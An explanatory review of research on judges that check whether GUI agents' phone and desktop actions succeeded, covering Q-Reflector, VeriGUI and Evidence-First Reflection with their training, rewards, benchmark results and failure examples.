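In one of Guo and colleagues' MobileWorld examples, the task is to set the phone's brightness to the minimum. The agent, which runs on GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, needs to scroll through the settings to find the "Display" entry. At step 2, it swipes but the list doesn't move. Without Q-Reflector, the agent makes seven more failed attempts to scroll, then switches to the search function at step 10 and finishes the task at step 15.

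In the run with Q-Reflector, the judge writes a postcondition that the list should scroll and show new entries. It finds no change in the screenshots and rejects the swipe. The agent receives the two checks and a general instruction not to repeat the same coordinates or text. It then swipes upward, and "Display" comes into view. Q-Reflector accepts this step because "Display" contains the brightness controls, although the brightness hasn't changed. The agent finishes at step 7.

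A pixel comparison would also have detected the failed swipe, but it couldn't have shown that revealing "Display" was progress. Both runs completed the task, so the eight steps that Q-Reflector saved don't affect the success rate. This is a single example, and the agent might have recovered sooner on another attempt.

The evidence that conditions help in general comes from *StepReflect*. Guo and colleagues compared a judge that received the conditions as input, instead of writing them itself, with a judge that received only descriptions of the screens and the other material.

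| Input to the trained judge | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without conditions | 67.21% | 91.90% | 79.6% |
| With conditions | 86.79% | 76.12% | 81.5% |

The conditions led the judge to accept far more valid steps but also to miss more invalid ones, so balanced accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. A likely explanation is that a judge without a stated local effect uses a more demanding standard, such as whether the subgoal is complete. The condition gives it a smaller change to look for, which is easier to find, sometimes even when the step was a mistake.

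Many agents don't supply conditions, including MAI-UI, which Guo and colleagues used in their MobileWorld runs, so Q-Reflector writes its own. Both versions of the paper report the same scores for their trained judge on the 1,082 actions, so those scores don't show whether it matters who writes the conditions. When Guo and colleagues tried conditions with other judges, the effect was mixed. This makes sense, because the quality of a condition depends on the model that writes it. For example, if the postcondition for tapping the plus button required a saved alarm, it would lead the judge to reject a correct tap.

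Timing could also matter. Q-Reflector runs after the action, when the model has already seen the new screen and could adjust its expectation to match the result. VeriGUI avoids this by writing down the expected effect before the phone carries out the action.

### How training changed the judge

To train Q-Reflector, Guo and colleagues collected 882 transitions, 517 valid and 365 invalid, from two benchmarks other than AndroidWorld. These covered 45 tasks and 40 apps. They used both real and artificial failures, making the artificial ones by pairing the screen before an action with the wrong screen after it. The wrong screen could be the same screen again, an earlier or later screen from the same run, or a screen from a different task. They did not use this method for the test set.

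Training then had four stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct verdict and a reason for each example.
2. In distillation, GPT-5.2 acted as a teacher. It wrote longer explanations that described both screens, identified the change, compared it with the intended effect and gave a verdict. The model learned to answer in the same way.
3. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answered each example four times. Training made answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.
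4. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learned from pairs of its own answers to the same example, one right and one wrong, to prefer the right one.

The next table shows how the judge did on the 1,082 test actions after each stage.

| Latest stage completed | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.05% | 81.02% | 74.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.12% | 83.16% | 81.1% |
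| Distillation | 69.17% | 90.41% | 79.8% |
| GRPO | 75.04% | 87.42% | 81.2% |
| DPO | 86.79% | 76.12% | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the gain in balanced accuracy came from the first stage. The other three stages changed it by less than half a point overall, but they substantially changed the kinds of errors the judge made. After distillation, the share of valid steps it rejected fell from 31% to 13%, while the share of invalid steps it accepted rose from 10% to 24%.

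Distillation also made the other three Qwen models stricter. Across all four, the share of valid steps accepted fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, and the share of invalid steps rejected rose by 7 to 14. This may be because the teacher, GPT-5.2, is itself a strict judge. Guo and colleagues kept their corrected labels as the right answers, but the models could still have learned from GPT-5.2's explanations to look for reasons to reject a step.

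Guo and colleagues meant the GRPO stage to counter this strictness. They considered false rejections more harmful than false acceptances, because a false rejection can make an agent redo good work or give up. They set the rewards accordingly.

| | Valid step | Invalid step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | +2.5 | −2.0 |
| Judge rejects | −2.5 | +2.0 |

We can work out how much these rewards should favour acceptance. If the judge thinks a step has probability p of being valid, its average reward is:

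for accepting: 2.5p − 2(1 − p) = 4.5p − 2

for rejecting: 2(1 − p) − 2.5p = 2 − 4.5p

Accepting is better when p is above 4/9, or about 44%. With equal rewards, the threshold would be 50%, so the rewards favour acceptance only slightly. VeriGUI's training instead penalises false acceptance more than false rejection.

Even this slight preference might disappear, depending on how the GRPO software handles the scores. Standard GRPO subtracts the average score of the four answers to an example from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation. All four answers concern the same step, which is either valid or invalid. Suppose three are right and one is wrong. The scores are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and −2.5 if the step is valid, and 2, 2, 2 and −2 if it is invalid. In both cases, each right answer ends up with about +0.58 and the wrong one with about −1.73. The only remaining differences would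 come from small extra rewards for correct formatting and for citing evidence.

The judge accepted more valid steps after GRPO, but that doesn't show that the unequal rewards worked. Before GRPO, most of its mistakes were rejections of valid steps, so any training that corrected its mistakes would probably have made it more lenient.

The same reasoning may explain the larger shift during DPO. Guo and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 647 examples and kept the 228 that received both right and wrong answers. Of these, 162 were valid steps and 66 were invalid, so most of the examples trained the judge to say "Yes" where it had sometimes said "No".

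*StepReflect* gives only weak evidence that the order of the last two training stages matters, and the comparison needs to be repeated. When Guo and colleagues ran DPO before GRPO, the judge accepted 75.04% of valid steps and rejected 87.42% of invalid ones, which is much stricter than the final Q-Reflector. But the paper reports exactly the same figures for a judge trained with GRPO and no DPO. Either GRPO happened to cancel every effect of DPO, or the paper lists one result twice.

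A judge trained with a simpler recipe, going straight from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO, had a slightly higher balanced accuracy of 82.9%. It accepted 83.20% of valid steps and rejected 82.52% of invalid ones. Guo and colleagues preferred the version that accepted the most valid steps. They compared the versions on the same 1,082 actions they used for the final score, so that score may be a little too high.

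### Does the judge help agents complete tasks?

For the live runs, Guo and colleagues tested two agents on the 117 MobileWorld tasks. One ran on GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and the other on MAI-UI-8B, another model trained to operate phones. They ran each agent in three setups: without a separate check, with self-judgement, and with Q-Reflector.

| Judge | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | MAI-UI-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No separate check | 29.06% (34 tasks) | 21.37% (25 tasks) |
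| Self-judgement | 39.32% (46 tasks) | 30.77% (36 tasks) |
| Q-Reflector | 46.15% (54 tasks) | 35.90% (42 tasks) |

Self-judgement helped both agents, even GUI-Owl, which had accepted 42% of the invalid steps in the test on 1,082 actions. A lenient judge can apparently still be useful, perhaps because it catches the most obvious failures and rarely interferes with good steps. The result also suggests that a model can detect a mistake when asked about it directly, even if it misses it while choosing its next action.

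If we treat the runs as independent samples of 117 tasks, a gap has to be about 12 percentage points, or 14 tasks, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Q-Reflector's gains over no separate check exceed this, at 20 tasks with GUI-Owl and 17 with MAI-UI. The gains from self-judgement, 12 and 11 tasks, fall a little short for each agent alone but are more convincing together. Q-Reflector's lead over self-judgement, eight and six tasks, could easily be chance. A task-by-task comparison could detect smaller differences, since every version attempted the same tasks.

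Repeated runs of the same agent can differ by this much. *Coati* (2026) reports three trials of one agent on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, with success rates of 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%, a difference of eight tasks between the best and worst trials. Differences in set-up matter too. In *State2State* (2026), the unmodified MAI-UI-8B completed 27.5% of the same 117 MobileWorld tasks, about 6 percentage points more than in Guo and colleagues' run without a separate check.

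It is also unclear how far a specially trained judge improves on self-judgement. The judge in *StepReflect* helped MAI-UI complete 35 tasks, one fewer than MAI-UI later completed by judging itself. Q-Reflector's 42 tasks may be due to better judging, since it writes its own conditions, but the seven-task difference between the two versions could again be due to chance.

In the earlier runs, GPT-5.2 also served as a judge for two agents on MobileWorld. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, MAI-UI completed 30 tasks, up from 25. Seed-2.0-Pro, a stronger model from ByteDance, completed 48 tasks without a judge, 40 with GPT-5.2 and 49 with the trained judge. GPT-5.2 rejected 19.3% of Seed-2.0-Pro's steps, and 42 runs ended early. The trained judge rejected 11.3%, and 19 runs ended early.

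The loss of eight tasks could be chance, but the early endings suggest a real problem with false rejections. They also suggest why a strict judge might help a weak agent, which makes more mistakes for the judge to catch, but harm a strong one, which takes more good steps that the judge could wrongly reject.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the judges in two existing agents, M3A and Agent-SAMA, and tested them on 36 medium-difficulty AndroidWorld tasks. They chose medium tasks because easy ones leave little room for improvement, and agents often fail hard ones for reasons that a judge can't fix.

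| Judge | M3A | Agent-SAMA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14 of 36 tasks | 21 of 36 tasks |
| Trained judge, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO only | 12 of 36 tasks | 18 of 36 tasks |
| Trained judge, all four stages | 16 of 36 tasks | 20 of 36 tasks |

The judge with only two training stages had the highest balanced accuracy on the 1,082 actions, but both agents completed the fewest tasks with it. This fits Guo and colleagues' view that accepting valid steps matters more than balanced accuracy alone, but the differences are only two to four tasks, too few to settle the question. The runs suggest that a small trained judge can replace GPT-5.2 without an obvious loss.

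Better memory can also improve an agent. An agent that forgets a date while switching from its email to the calendar can fail even if a judge correctly assesses every tap. In *From Interaction to Capability* (2026), an agent built on Qwen3-VL-32B completed 12.0% of the 117 MobileWorld tasks on its own and 34.2% with a better system for remembering what it had achieved.

### What each check costs

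In *StepReflect*, the final judge's answers averaged 93 tokens, while those of a version trained without GRPO averaged 205, with almost the same accuracy. Q-Reflector's conditions and checks also use tokens at every step, and the agent has to read the checks when the judge sends them as feedback.

The API charges in the earlier runs show roughly how much a local judge could save. For MAI-UI, which ran locally, GPT-5.2's checks cost $3.16 across all 117 tasks, or less than three cents per task. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the trained judge cut M3A's bill for 36 tasks from $30.00 to $22.80, and Agent-SAMA's from $46.00 to $37.50. Most of both bills therefore came from the agents' other model calls.

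With Seed-2.0-Pro, the API bill was $15.86 without a judge, $22.21 with GPT-5.2 and $14.60 with the trained judge. The last figure may be lowest because some runs ended sooner. These amounts exclude the hardware and electricity needed to run the local models.

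## VeriGUI and checking against a predicted effect

VeriGUI, the agent introduced in *Don't Act Blindly*, judges its actions without a separate model call. In a single answer, its model judges the last action, chooses the next one and predicts that action's effect. It then checks the prediction against the following screen. *InfiGUIAgent* (2025) used a similar cycle of expectation and reflection. Zhang and colleagues trained VeriGUI to make this check using artificial failures and a reward for correct verdicts. They built two versions on the open Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

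### One cycle

At each step, VeriGUI receives the user's task, a list of recent actions, the last action with its expected effect, and one screenshot of the current screen. It then writes its reasoning, a verdict on the last action, a new action and a new expected effect, in that order. The verdict is SUCCESS if the screen matches the expected effect and NO_CHANGE if it doesn't.

One of Zhang and colleagues' cases is an agent that tries to open an app but gets the coordinates wrong. In the alarm task, the cycle might look like this:

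| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Home screen | Home screen |
| Reasoning | The alarms are in the clock app | The clock app should be open, but the home screen is still there, so the tap probably missed |
| Verdict on the last action | SUCCESS (the default at the first step) | NO_CHANGE |
| Action | Tap just below the clock icon | Tap the middle of the clock icon |
| Expected effect | The clock app opens | The clock app opens |

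At step 3, the clock app is open, so the verdict is SUCCESS and the agent moves on to the plus button. In the original case, the untrained model repeated its failed action endlessly. After the first stage of training, it sometimes noticed the failure but still got stuck in short loops. After the second stage, it recovered on the first attempt.

Unlike the Q-Reflector judge of Guo and colleagues, VeriGUI can't adjust its expectation to fit the result. But it is given only the current screenshot, so it has to compare that with the written prediction instead of the previous screenshot. "The clock app opens" is easy to check this way, but "The list scrolls down" is harder because a list that has scrolled can look much like one that hasn't. The prediction would have to name an entry that should appear.

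Predictions can also be wrong or too vague. In one of the paper's examples, the agent predicts that a map "or route options may appear", which would be true of many screens. A wrong prediction could lead the agent to reject a correct tap, for example if it expects the plus button to open a form with every alarm setting but gets a time picker.

Even a perfect comparison tests only E, whether the action had its intended effect. If the agent opens the calendar on purpose when it needs the clock, the calendar appears as predicted and the verdict is SUCCESS. The model can check V, whether the step helps with the task, only through its general reasoning.

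The extra text makes each step slower. Over 50 recorded tasks, VeriGUI-7B took 2.40 seconds per step, compared with 1.29 for the model it was built on. The difference per task was proportionally smaller, at 14.6 seconds compared with 11.3, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the agent breaking out of loops sooner.

### Failures made from recordings

A model needs examples of failed actions to learn this check, and recorded demonstrations rarely label them. Practising on live phones would produce real failures, but this is slow and can require dozens of emulators. Zhang and colleagues instead created failed examples from AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks with about 15,000 for training.

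For a success example, the model sees the screen that followed the recorded action, and the correct verdict is SUCCESS. For a failure example, VeriGUI keeps the screen from before the action. GPT-4o generates a plausible wrong action and a prediction of its effect, and the history states that the agent carried out this action. The correct answer is NO_CHANGE, followed by a diagnosis and the action that would have been right on that screen.

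The wrong actions come in five kinds. The last column is a rough guess at what would happen if an agent made the same mistake on a real phone.

| Mistake | Share of failure examples | Would the screen stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates slightly off | 30% | Often, if the tap lands on empty space |
| Wrong type of action, such as a long press instead of a tap | 25% | Often not, since a menu may open |
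| Wrong button or icon | 20% | Usually not |
| Waiting when the app needs input | 15% | Usually |
| Tap on an empty area | 10% | Usually |

In the training examples, the screen stays the same after all five kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption that a failed action leaves the phone as it was "failure idempotency". This assumption makes failure examples easy to produce, but it looks doubtful for the second and third kinds, which make up 45% of the failure examples.

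*VeriGUI* supports the assumption with the 72.3% figure for timeouts from repeated ineffective actions. But that figure comes from *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), which counted every failure in which the agent ran out of steps, whatever the reason. In its example, an agent deletes a default file name one character at a time until it reaches the step limit. Each tap works and changes the screen, but the method is very inefficient.

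*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of iPhone tasks, found stuck loops in 60 of 119 failed runs by the open model Qwen3.5 in one setting, including a run with 38 identical swipes in a row. But it did not separate loops from continued effort in the stronger models' timeouts, because an automatic count would also flag harmless repeated scrolling. So we can't tell from the 72.3% how many failed actions leave the screen unchanged.

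The artificial failures also differ from the slow networks and interruptions that motivate *Don't Act Blindly*. Those can make a sensible tap fail, whereas in the artificial failures the action in the history is always wrong. A model could therefore learn to spot the odd action in the text without looking closely at the screenshot, which would not help when a sensible tap has no effect.

### A reward that penalises false success

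VeriGUI's training uses two of the methods behind Q-Reflector. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on a mix of 70% success examples and 30% failure examples, and the second is GRPO with six answers per example. The GRPO score for each answer has three parts:

reward = action + 0.5 × effect + 0.5 × verdict

The action part is +1 if the new action is correct and −1 otherwise. The effect part measures how close the predicted effect is in meaning to one written by GPT-4o, and it counts only if the action is correct. The verdict part depends on what happened to the previous action:

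| Model's verdict | The action had succeeded | The action had failed |
|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | +1 | −2 |
| NO_CHANGE | −0.5 | +1 |

Zhang and colleagues penalise a false claim of success most heavily because later steps build on it. An agent that wrongly believes it has opened the clock app will look for an alarm button that isn't there. Wrongly doubting a success often leads only to an extra look or a harmless repeated tap.

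We can work out how sure the model should be before it claims success. If the previous action succeeded with probability p, the average verdict reward is:

for SUCCESS: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

for NO_CHANGE: (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p

SUCCESS is the better answer only when p is above 2/3, or about 67%. With Q-Reflector's rewards, the threshold is about 44%, so the two teams disagree about which error is worse.

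As with Q-Reflector, GRPO's rescaling cancels the asymmetry if the six answers differ only in their verdicts. But VeriGUI's answers often differ in their actions too, and then the verdict matters more on failure examples. A wrong verdict lowers the total reward by 1.5 points after a failure and 0.75 after a success, while a wrong action lowers it by at least 2 in both cases. Training therefore probably still produces some of the intended caution.

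The action still affects the score most. An answer with the right action, a good prediction and a false claim of success scores about 0.45, while one with the wrong action and an honest verdict scores −0.5. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version with equal penalties, so their results don't show whether unequal penalties helped.

### Loop rate and recovery rate

To test the agent, Zhang and colleagues made failures in the same way from AndroidControl's test recordings. They report the loop rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent repeats the failed action, and the recovery rate, which is the share in which it chooses the correct one. The table also gives the remaining share, in which the agent tries a different wrong action, and each model's accuracy on steps with no artificial failure.

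| Model | Loop rate | Recovery rate | Different wrong action | Ordinary steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% | 67.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% | 48.0% | 42.2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.3% | 10.7% | 46.0% | 35.5% |
| UI-S1-7B | 20.5% | 43.6% | 35.9% | 44.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% | 41.1% | 47.7% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3% | 51.1% | 24.6% | 46.6% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% | 31.9% | 51.1% |

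VeriGUI-7B recovers most often, but GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and UI-TARS-7B repeat failed actions slightly less. GPT-5.1 has the lowest loop rate but recovers in only about a fifth of cases. An agent can therefore avoid repeating a failed action without finding one that works.

The last column suggests that recovery rate mostly measures something other than judgement. Since the screen hasn't changed, the correct recovery is the action that was already correct for that screen, and a model could find it by ignoring the history and looking at the screen. For most of these models, recovery rate is within about five percentage points of ordinary accuracy. GPT-5.1's low score seems to come from choosing the wrong target or text. On ordinary steps, it picks the right type of action 70.1% of the time but gets the target or text right only 30.0% of the time. OS-Atlas is the clear exception because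 it does far worse after an artificial failure than on ordinary steps, so the false history does seem to mislead it.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often VeriGUI's verdicts are correct. This is surprising, because the paper is about these verdicts and every artificial example comes with a known answer. VeriGUI could wrongly write SUCCESS and still choose the right action, or correctly write NO_CHANGE and repeat its mistake. Without separate accuracy figures for successful and failed actions, we can't compare VeriGUI with the judges that Guo and colleagues tested, or tell whether the penalty for false success made it reject too many successful actions.

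Desktop agents can differ widely in how often they notice errors and still recover about equally often. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that took over a task just after a mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised 65.4% of the errors, and an agent combining GPT-5.1 with a smaller model for aiming recognised 34.6%. When they took over immediately after the mistake, both completed about 55% of the tasks. A language model judged recognition from each agent's written output, so an agent that corrected its course without mentioning the error may have been counted as unaware.

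### What the failure examples and rewards added

Zhang and colleagues also trained variants of the 3B version. The first four variants in the table below were fine-tuned on data with different shares of failure examples. The last three start from the variant with 30% failure examples and add GRPO with one, two or all three parts of the reward.

| Training | Ordinary steps correct | Loop rate | Recovery rate |
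|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| No failure examples | 42.6% | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| 10% failures | 42.1% | 29.6% | 30.3% |
| 30% failures | 41.7% | 26.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% failures | 39.2% | 27.1% | 45.4% |
| GRPO, action reward only | 42.9% | 25.5% | 44.9% |
| GRPO, action and verdict | 44.2% | 25.4% | 48.1% |
| GRPO, all three parts | 46.6% | 24.3% | 51.1% |

The paper's best evidence that the failure examples work comes from varying their share of the training data. The model trained only on successes got 42.6% of ordinary steps right but recovered from just 29.7% of failures, apparently because it had learned to rely on its history. With 30% failure examples, recovery rose by about 16 points and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. With 10%, there was almost no effect, and 50% lowered ordinary accuracy without improving recovery.

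The rewards made a smaller difference. GRPO with the action reward alone left recovery roughly unchanged. Rewarding verdicts raised recovery by about three points, and rewarding predictions added another three. The verdict reward barely changed the loop rate, which is odd if its main effect was to make the model notice failures. The prediction reward also raised accuracy on ordinary steps, so part of its benefit may have come from the model choosing better actions in general.

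All of the trained versions wrote down expected effects, even the one trained without any failures, so the experiments don't compare checking against a predicted effect with simply asking the model whether its last action worked. That comparison would be the most direct test of VeriGUI's central idea.

### Wrong pages and slow pages

Because there are only two verdicts, NO_CHANGE covers every kind of mismatch. Suppose a tap meant for the clock icon opens the calendar. The expected effect didn't occur, so by the paper's definition the verdict is NO_CHANGE, even though the whole screen has changed. Mobile-Agent-v2 has separate verdicts for taps that open the wrong page and taps that do nothing.

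VeriGUI can express the difference in its reasoning, and it has an action for going back. But its written format for a failed step begins by noting that the screen is unchanged, and in all of its failure examples the agent is still on the page where it started. This training therefore gives it no practice at finding its way back from another page.

A slow page is a third case labelled NO_CHANGE. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the agent taps "Compose" in an email app and still sees the inbox. It suspects the network, waits two seconds and then gets the compose screen. Waiting is sensible here, but it depends on the agent's guess about the cause, since NO_CHANGE would be equally correct if the tap had missed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover unintended pages, partly completed changes or crashes.

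Agents on real phones often go off course. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), a separate group, recorded 11 models on 169 tasks in *How GUI Agents Fail*. They labelled steps that changed nothing separately from steps that left every known route to the goal. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was off course in about half of its steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed the most tasks (63.9%), was off course in 12% of its steps with detailed instructions and 19% with brief ones.

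Recovery in this benchmark means getting back to a useful route. Unexpectedly, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered from fewer than 60% of its detours, the lowest share of any model, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B recovered from about 80% but completed no more than 15% of the tasks. The stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to recover from. VeriGUI's artificial test avoids this problem by giving every model ready-made failures, but it leaves out detours altogether.

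### Results on whole tasks

Zhang and colleagues also simulated whole tasks from the recordings. A correct action brought up the next recorded screen, a wrong one returned the same screen, and the agent could take up to twice the recorded number of steps. VeriGUI-7B completed 23.5% of the tasks, 16.7% without a mistake and 6.8% after recovering from at least one. UI-TARS-7B completed 13.3%, 10.0% of them without a mistake and 3.3% after recovering. The simulation is lenient, because a mistake uses up a step but never takes the agent to another page or changes a setting. VeriGUI-3B still completed only 5.6% of tasks with nine or more steps, and the average MobileWorld task is far longer than nine steps.

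AndroidWorld is a harder test of the idea because its apps respond to wrong taps. VeriGUI-7B completed 25.1% of the tasks, or about 29 of 116. The model it was built on completed 14.9%. UI-S1-7B completed 22.7%, about three tasks fewer than VeriGUI, and that difference could easily be chance. These scores are low by late-2026 standards and for models of this size. *MemGUI-Bench* lists AndroidWorld scores of 66.4% for GUI-Owl-7B and 49.1% for UI-Venus-7B.

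Zhang and colleagues take the gain over the original model as a sign that VeriGUI has learned a general habit of checking itself. The gain could also come from training on thousands of recorded phone tasks, which improved the 3B model's ordinary accuracy by 11 points even without failure examples. Running that success-only version on AndroidWorld would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers tested it only on recordings.

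## Evidence-First Reflection and missed screen changes

A judge can give a wrong verdict because it missed a change on the screen or misinterpreted it. Suppose the agent taps the vibration switch in the alarm task, and the switch moves from on to off. A judge that misses this small movement will reject the tap as ineffective, and so will one that detects the movement but misreads the new position as "on". Highlighting the switch might prevent the first error, but the second occurs even when the judge has detected the movement.

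The most detailed count of these two kinds of error comes from desktop computers. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined the failed runs of an agent that used the Mobile-Agent-v3 framework and the GUI-Owl-32B model. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of Linux desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting.

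### What went wrong in 61 failed runs

The agent failed 223 tasks, and Ma and colleagues attributed 61 of these failures (27%) to the judge. In 43 of the 61, the judge misread what changed on the screen. In the other 18, it read the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

In one run, the agent had to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked next to the "2", and a thin text cursor appeared. The judge reported no visible change and rejected the click. The agent clicked the same place three more times, got the same verdict each time, and never finished the task.

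In another run, the agent had to enter a course into the Wednesday 12:00 slot of a timetable. The judge approved the step because the right text appeared in the right cell, but it missed that the agent had also deleted the contents of other cells. Missing a change can therefore make a judge too lenient, as it did here, or too strict, as when missing the cursor led to false rejections.

Screen changes should be easier to spot on a phone than on a desktop. Ma and colleagues note that desktop screens have more complex layouts and are often several times, sometimes dozens of times, larger than phone screens. A phone also usually shows one app at a time, and a tap often replaces the whole page. Misread changes therefore probably make up a smaller share of judges' errors on phones than 43 out of 61. Judges can still miss changes to text cursors, small switches and counters.

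### Describing the changes before judging them

The usual judge compares the screens and decides whether the action worked in a single answer. Ma and colleagues split this work up in a method they call Evidence-First Reflection:

1. A program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel in greyscale. It ignores tiny specks and changes in the status bar at the top, and merges changed regions that lie close together. (The phone agent *Coati* makes a pixel comparison on the phone itself.)
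2. The program draws a numbered red box around each changed region on both screenshots. On the earlier one, it also marks where the agent clicked or dragged.
3. The model describes what changed in each box. It knows the type and position of the action, such as a click at certain coordinates, but not what the agent was trying to do.
4. The model labels each change as relevant to the action or as noise, such as a clock moving forward a minute. The noise and its boxes are then left out.
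5. In a second call, the model receives the cleaned-up screenshots, the descriptions and the intended action. It decides whether the action succeeded, missed its target, or was the wrong action to take.

The judging model receives the agent's intention only at the last step because models, like people, can see what they expect to see. If it has already been told that the agent wanted to open a menu, it may report one that never appeared. Guo and colleagues' Q-Reflector instead starts from the intended effect.

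In one example, the agent clicks "By date" in Chrome's browsing history. The program finds five changed regions.

| Box | What changed | Kept as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mouse pointer moved away | Yes |
| 2 | The page's address changed | Yes |
| 3 | The selected view changed from "By group" to "By date" | Yes |
| 4 | The message in the middle of the page changed | Yes |
| 5 | The clock moved forward | No |

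The judge then approves the click based on boxes 2 to 4. This is an easy case that the original judge also got right.

The new judge helped in both of the harder runs above. It detected the text cursor beside the "2", and the agent then selected the character and made it a subscript. In the timetable, it detected that text was missing from other cells and rejected the step. The agent undid its edit and entered the course again without damaging anything else.

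The instructions for the last step tell the model to trust its written description over the screenshots if they conflict. If the model described a change wrongly, or dismissed an important one as noise, its verdict will probably be wrong too.

### More accurate verdicts, more completed tasks

Ma and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand at every step of GUI-Owl-32B's runs. The judge's accuracy rose from 80.39% to 87.50%. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the judge improved more on valid or invalid steps. The agent also took different steps in the two sets of runs, so the two judges were not tested on exactly the same steps.

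Failures attributed to the judge fell from 61 to 27. Most of the drop came from misread screen changes, which fell from 43 to 14. Wrong conclusions fell only from 18 to 13, as expected from a method that mainly helps the judge detect what changed on the screen.

The agent also completed more tasks with every model Ma and colleagues tried. The next table shows averages over three runs and includes results on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks.

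| Model | OSWorld-Verified, usual judge | With Evidence-First Reflection | WindowsAgentArena, usual judge | With Evidence-First Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 37.82% | 44.91% | 29.04% | 34.24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.36% | 38.38% | 31.60% | 37.55% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.36% | 59.74% | 47.40% | 52.88% |
| Seed-1.8 | 44.88% | 49.16% | 48.16% | 51.32% |

The average gain was 5.94 percentage points on the Linux tasks (about 21 tasks) and 4.95 points on the Windows tasks (between seven and eight tasks). Repeated runs differed by much less, so the evidence that the new judge helps is stronger than for most of the phone judges covered so far, whose developers often did only one run on about a hundred tasks.

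Ma and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 between the judge's accuracy and the share of tasks completed, but it comes from only ten data points, one for each of five types of task with each of the two judges. Tasks that are easy for the agent are probably easy for the judge as well. More of the agent's steps are valid on easy tasks, which raises the accuracy of any judge that tends to approve. The correlation could therefore be high even if the verdicts had no effect on the agent. The comparison in the table is better evidence, because there the researchers changed only the judge.

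It is less clear why the new judge helped. The next table breaks down GUI-Owl-32B's failures on the Linux tasks by application.

| Application | Failures with the usual judge | Attributed to the judge | Failures with the new judge | Attributed to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 37 | 23 | 41 | 11 |
| Impress (slides) | 31 | 12 | 30 | 2 |
| Writer (documents) | 14 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
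| Chrome | 26 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| GIMP (images) | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Several applications | 77 | 17 | 70 | 11 |
| Others | 27 | 2 | 27 | 2 |
| All | 223 | 61 | 199 | 27 |

In Calc and Impress, failures attributed to the judge fell from 35 to 13, but total failures rose from 68 to 71. In Writer, Chrome and GIMP, total failures fell from 51 to 31, even though only seven of those 51 had been attributed to the judge. Most of the extra successes came from applications where the judge had apparently caused few failures.

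Some of this may be chance, since the numbers for each application are small. The new judge's more detailed feedback may also have helped the planner in runs where the old judge made no obvious mistake. In Calc and Impress, many agents may have recovered from a wrong verdict and then failed for another reason. The 61 failures are therefore a poor estimate of how many more tasks would have succeeded with a perfect judge.

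### When the judge is right and the agent still fails

One of the Impress tasks shows how this can happen. The agent had to move a table to the bottom of a slide. Its first drag had no effect, and its second moved the text instead of the table. The new judge correctly rejected both, but the agent didn't undo the second drag. It kept moving things and saved the slide with the layout still wrong. The agent also failed with the usual judge, which approved every drag.

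The new judge can also detect a problem and dismiss it. In a GIMP task, the agent had to export an image as "export.jpg". It typed the name without clearing the old ending, which produced "export.jpg.jpg". The judge detected the doubled ending but attributed it to the system and labelled it harmless, and the agent exported the image under the wrong name. Better perception can't fix this kind of error, because the judge had already read the name correctly.

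With the new judge, about four Linux tasks went from failure to success for every one that went from success to failure. On the Windows tasks, the ratio was a little over two to one. Some of the changes in both directions are probably run-to-run variation.

### Which parts of the method matter

Ma and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method and ran GUI-Owl-32B on the Linux tasks again.

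| Version of the judge | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 44.83% |
| The model knows the intended action while describing changes | 43.45% |
| Separate description, but no boxes | 42.11% |
| Boxes, but no separate description | 38.13% |
| Usual judge | 37.86% |
| Full method, but no screenshots for the verdict | 34.25% |

Marking screen changes with boxes alone gained only about one task over the usual judge. Having the model describe the changes before judging gained about 15 tasks, and adding boxes to that gained another ten. Marking a change does not seem to help much unless the model also has to describe it.

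The separate description requires a second model call, so the judge produces more text before its verdict, and some of the benefit could come from this extra reasoning. A fairer comparison would give the usual judge a similar amount of reasoning without splitting the task. Hiding the intended action gained about five tasks, which is only weak evidence that knowing the intention biases the description.

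The worst version based its verdict on the descriptions alone. It completed about 13 fewer tasks than the usual judge, which receives both screens. A list of changes can leave out how they fit together on the page or relate to what stayed the same. This is a reason to be careful with any design that turns a screen into text and then discards the image.

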